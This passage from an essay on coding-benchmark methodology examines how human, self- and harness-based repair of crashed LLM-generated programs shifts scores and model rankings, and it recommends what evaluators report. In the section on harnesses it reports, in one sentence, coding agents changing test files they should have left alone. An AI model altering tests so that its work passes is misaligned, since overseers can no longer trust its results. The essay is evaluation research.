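Overall, the number of correct scripts rose from 58 to 121 out of 162 (35.8% to 74.7%). On the four simpler problems it rose from 53 to 105 out of 108, so nearly every formulation of those problems was sound. On the two large warehouse problems it rose only from 5 to 16 out of 54.

The two-agent method's advantage over the single call was almost entirely in coding. It led by 44 percentage points as generated, but by 9 after correction. Most of the remaining gap came from five single-call answers that contained no complete script to correct. Without those five, the single call got 37 of 49 right (76%), against 42 of 54 (78%) for two agents. The as-generated scores alone could wrongly suggest that agents formulate problems much better.

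The models' rankings also changed. With two agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro led before correction and GPT-5 led after it. The researchers take this as a sign that reliable coding and good modelling are separate traits, which is plausible, but each lead was a single script out of 18. Across all three methods, Gemini had 21 correct scripts before correction, GPT-5 had 19 and DeepSeek had 18. After correction, they had 41, 41 and 39. These differences are too small to rank the models in either case.

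The correctors could see the reference model, so only their rule kept them from improving a formulation. Of the 104 failed scripts, 41 still failed after correction, which is some evidence that the correctors followed the rule. Seven of these 41 now returned a valid schedule that was worse than the reference, which no script had done before.

Some corrections still required judgement. In seven cases, a script set the start or end of an optional task equal to another time. If the task doesn't take place, the solver treats that start or end as zero, which can make a sound model infeasible. The researchers classed this as a misuse of the library, but a stricter grader might call it a wrong constraint. They describe this mistake on the largest warehouse problem, where only four scripts were right after correction, so a stricter ruling would probably have barely changed the total.

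The researchers have published the generated scripts and a diagnosis of each. Someone could give the 81 crashed scripts to a repairer that can't see the problem and compare its results with the human corrections. The comparison would show how many sound solutions the repairer loses and how many unsound ones it rescues.

### People who fix programs before grading

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* used human repairers on a larger programming project. Three models had to write a program that builds a family tree of species from their DNA, following a fixed series of 14 prompts. Each model did this three times. A developer then fixed only the blocking errors that were easy to work out from the error message. Seven tests checked the program's final and intermediate results.

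| Model | Programs that ran untouched, out of 3 | Errors recorded | Tests passed in each run, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 1 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 9 | 2, 0, 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 13 | 3, 2, 5 |

The study's reason for fixing the programs was that a programmer would do the same, and that rejecting a whole project over a missing import would make the test less realistic. The fixes greatly changed the comparison. If programs that didn't run had scored zero, GPT-4.1 would have passed 7 tests in total and the other two models none. After the fixes, GPT-4.1 passed 11, DeepSeek 10 and Claude 5.

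The study names DeepSeek the best of the three for correctness because it had the best single run, although GPT-4.1 passed one more test overall. The test scores alone also don't show that DeepSeek's programs needed the most fixing. All three models are now old, but the same thing could happen with any models whose code crashes at different rates.

The study acknowledges that manual correction can introduce bias. One of its authors had written the reference program, so here too the safeguard was a rule rather than withholding information from the repairer. The rule is also hard to apply to some errors. For example, the one GPT-4.1 program that didn't run had a single recorded error, which the study classed as a logical error rather than a slip in syntax or naming.

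### Models that repair their own work

Self-repair can change a ranking too. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, asked four Claude models to describe how real software behaves by writing runnable JavaScript. The first task was a spinlock, which lets one thread of a program use a resource while others wait. The harness compared each model's code with 28 steps recorded from the real lock. Each model then saw every step it had got wrong, including what the real lock did, and rewrote its code once.

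| Model | Steps right before repair, out of 28 | Steps right after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 28 |
| Fable 5 | 14 | 28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 17 (28 in each of two repeats) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

Fable 5 was the most capable model tested, but its first description never released the lock during the test, which left it level with Sonnet. After one round of feedback, it was level with Opus. Sonnet's result varied between runs, so a benchmark that ran the repair only once could have placed it well behind the leaders or level with them. Haiku didn't improve even after three rounds of feedback.

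These failures were wrong answers rather than crashes, and the feedback contained the right answer for each failed step. A model could in principle have memorised those answers. Dubray found no sign of this in the repaired code, which also passed ten kinds of step that the feedback hadn't shown. That test was fairly weak because the right answer in all ten cases was that nothing changes.

Another of Dubray's experiments shows why a self-repair score can be a poor estimate of the solution score. The original format required a lot of extra structure around the description of the lock. When Dubray instead asked for a single plain function that takes the current state and returns the next one, all four models got all 28 steps right in each of five first attempts. Haiku had averaged 28.6% in the original format. It evidently understood the lock well enough, but could neither describe it in the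 harder format nor repair its mistakes there.

On a much harder task, repair also did damage. The models had to describe how one widely used program implements Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on a shared record. Each model wrote five descriptions, and none of the 20 passed every check. After one round of repair, four of Fable's and two of Opus's did. Sonnet fixed the steps it had been shown, but in three of its five descriptions it broke many others. In the worst case, the number of correct steps fell from 95 to 47, out of 97. A harness that rechecked only the reported mistakes would have counted these repairs as successes, so Dubray recommends rescoring everything after a repair and reporting the scores before and after.

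### Does the same help benefit every model equally?

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that help doesn't raise every model's score by the same amount, so it can affect rankings. In the paper, "harness" means the prompts, tools and saved lessons around a coding agent, a broader sense than a benchmark's scoring software. The researchers had three models fix bugs in eight programming languages, let each model improve its own harness over three rounds of practice, and tested the results on new tasks.

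Most of the gains came from correcting the agents' procedural slips. Agents changed test files they should have left alone, submitted code that didn't compile, or never ran the test that the fix was supposed to pass. The researchers count a slip as recoverable if the agent could already do the step properly and a rule written in advance would have prevented the failure. A recoverable slip is close to what METR calls a spurious failure.

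Among the slips the researchers could detect, they found no case where the better harness enabled a fix the model couldn't otherwise have produced. They don't claim this holds for other kinds of failure. Wrong fixes were the largest group of failures, at 38.7%, and the researchers deliberately designed their method to leave these alone.

The gains were very uneven. They were close to zero in Python for all three models, and small in every language for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini made few of the detectable slips, but it was also the weakest of the three models with a standard harness. A weak model can therefore gain little from this kind of help because its failures have other causes. The same would presumably be true of a repair loop.

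However, each model wrote its own harness improvements. GPT-5-mini may have gained little partly because it was bad at writing them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Self-repair has the same problem, since a model that gains nothing may have had no crashes to fix or may have been unable to fix them.

The harness can also change how models rank. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models with seven existing harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. By average score, Kimi-K3 came ninth with Claude Code and tied for third with OpenCode. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. The top position was more stable, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first with six of the seven harnesses. Each model attempted each task only once per harness, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

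These harnesses do much more than repair crashed code, so changing the repairer should normally have a smaller effect. Still, the results are a good reason to name the repairer with every reported score.

### One repairer for all, or each model its own?

Suppose two models formulate the same problems correctly, but one is worse at debugging. If each repairs its own code, the worse debugger gets a lower score. That is fair in a test of coding agents, where debugging is part of the job, but in a test of formulation it penalises the model for lacking a skill the benchmark isn't meant to measure.

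*Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* rejects asking each model to fix its own errors, partly because every model would have needed different prompts. A single repairer for all models removes that difference and makes the procedure easier to repeat.

But giving every model the same repairer doesn't guarantee that each gets equally good help. The repairer may be better at fixing code that uses one solver library than another, which favours models that use that library. It may also be better at reading code by models from its own developer. And if it is shown the problem, it will usually help weaker models more, as in the earlier numerical example.

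An evaluator could instead choose the best repairer for each model. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on another. Compared with one shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 percentage points but hardly changed average scores. For repairers, a gain of that size seems too small to justify making the comparison between models harder to interpret.

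A benchmark of formulation should probably use the same repairer for every model and keep it from seeing the problem. The evaluator can repeat the test with a second repairer from a different developer. If two models switch order in the ranking, the scores don't establish which one formulates better. In a benchmark of coding agents, each model should repair its own code under the same limits on rounds and tokens.

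Evaluators who want to measure debugging separately can't do so by comparing how much each model gains from self-repair, because each model starts from different mistakes. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) avoided this problem by saving 129 situations in which an AI agent had just made a mistake, such as changing the wrong record, and having different models continue from the same point. Most of the mistakes a model faced had been made by another model.

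They also scored correcting the mistake separately from finishing the task, and agents often did one without the other. On 18 customer-service mistakes known to be fixable, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 when given repair instructions but never achieved a complete recovery, which also required finishing the task and telling the user about the mistake. In another set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place. These agents were using tools, not repairing programs, but the same design would be easy to apply to program repair. An evaluator could give every model the same crashed programs and record whether each repaired program runs and whether it keeps the original solution.

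### What to report

*Prism* already keeps a record of how much help a model needed. The harness calls the Problem Fixer, which may be the tested model or a different one, only after the tested model has run out of attempts to correct its own program. In the later phases of the benchmark, *Prism* scores how much difficulty a model had with a problem as

λ(1 − r) + γn + βI

where r is the share of tests passed, n is the number of attempts, and I is 1 if the model needed the Fixer and 0 if it didn't. The evaluator chooses the weights λ, γ and β. A model that passes every test only after help therefore doesn't look the same as one that passes alone.

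The formula suits *Prism*'s purpose of searching for problems that are hard for a model. In a published score, reporting the three parts separately would be better, because the total depends on the weights and doesn't show why a model did badly. In *Prism*'s experiments, for example, Llama 3.1 405B often had the right logic but made syntax errors or ignored the required format, which is useful to know for anyone who could correct those mistakes.

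For a benchmark with a repair loop, the evidence supports reporting at least the following for each tested model:

- the score as generated
- the share of first programs that crashed
- the score after repair, based on a full rerun of all the tests
- the score after the same number of fresh attempts, with the rule for choosing among them
- the repairer's name and version, its full prompt, what it could see and its limit on rounds
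- the results of a check by hand of a random sample of repairs.

The scheduling study contains enough data to fill in most of this for its three methods. The table gives percentages. The last row counts a problem as solved if any of the three scripts a model wrote for it was right.

| | Single call | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right as generated | 14.8 | 33.3 | 59.3 |
| Crashed | 70.4 | 53.7 | 25.9 |
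| Right after correction | 68.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Right in at least one of three attempts | 38.9 | 66.7 | 77.8 |

Each row adds information missing from the score as generated. The crash rates show how much room there was for repair. The last row shows that trying again would have helped the single call much less than correction did, even if the reference answer were used to pick the best script. A model without the documentation probably tends to repeat the same coding mistakes. With two agents, three attempts solved as large a share of the problems as correction did of the scripts.

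Results also varied between repeated attempts. In 33 of the 54 combinations of method, model and problem, at least one script was right as generated, but all three were right in only five of those. Evaluators who run each model once should therefore give little weight to small differences in score. For repaired scores, they should repeat the repair as well as the first attempt, since Sonnet's score on the spinlock went from 17 to 28 with a new repair.

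It would also help to publish each program's result before and after repair, which takes little effort and shows what the totals hide.

Of the items on the list, only the check by hand shows directly who deserves the credit. Someone compares the original program with the repaired one and decides whether the repairer changed only the code or also the solution. The checker has to know the problem but shouldn't know which model wrote the program. A second person should check some of the same repairs independently, because the scheduling study's optional tasks show that reasonable people could disagree.

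Suppose that repair raises a model's score on 1,000 problems by 120 problems, or 12 points. The evaluator checks 60 of the 120 repairs and finds 6 in which the repairer added a missing constraint. The best estimate is then that 12 of the 120 extra problems, or 1.2 points, belong to the repairer. If the check had found none, the true share could still be as high as about 5%. (With no cases in a sample of n, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.)

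The evaluator should also sample the crashed programs that still scored zero after repair, to look for sound solutions that the repairer failed to restore. Without this second sample, the check can only lower the model's score, even when the model lost more points from the repairer's failures than it gained from the repairer's help.
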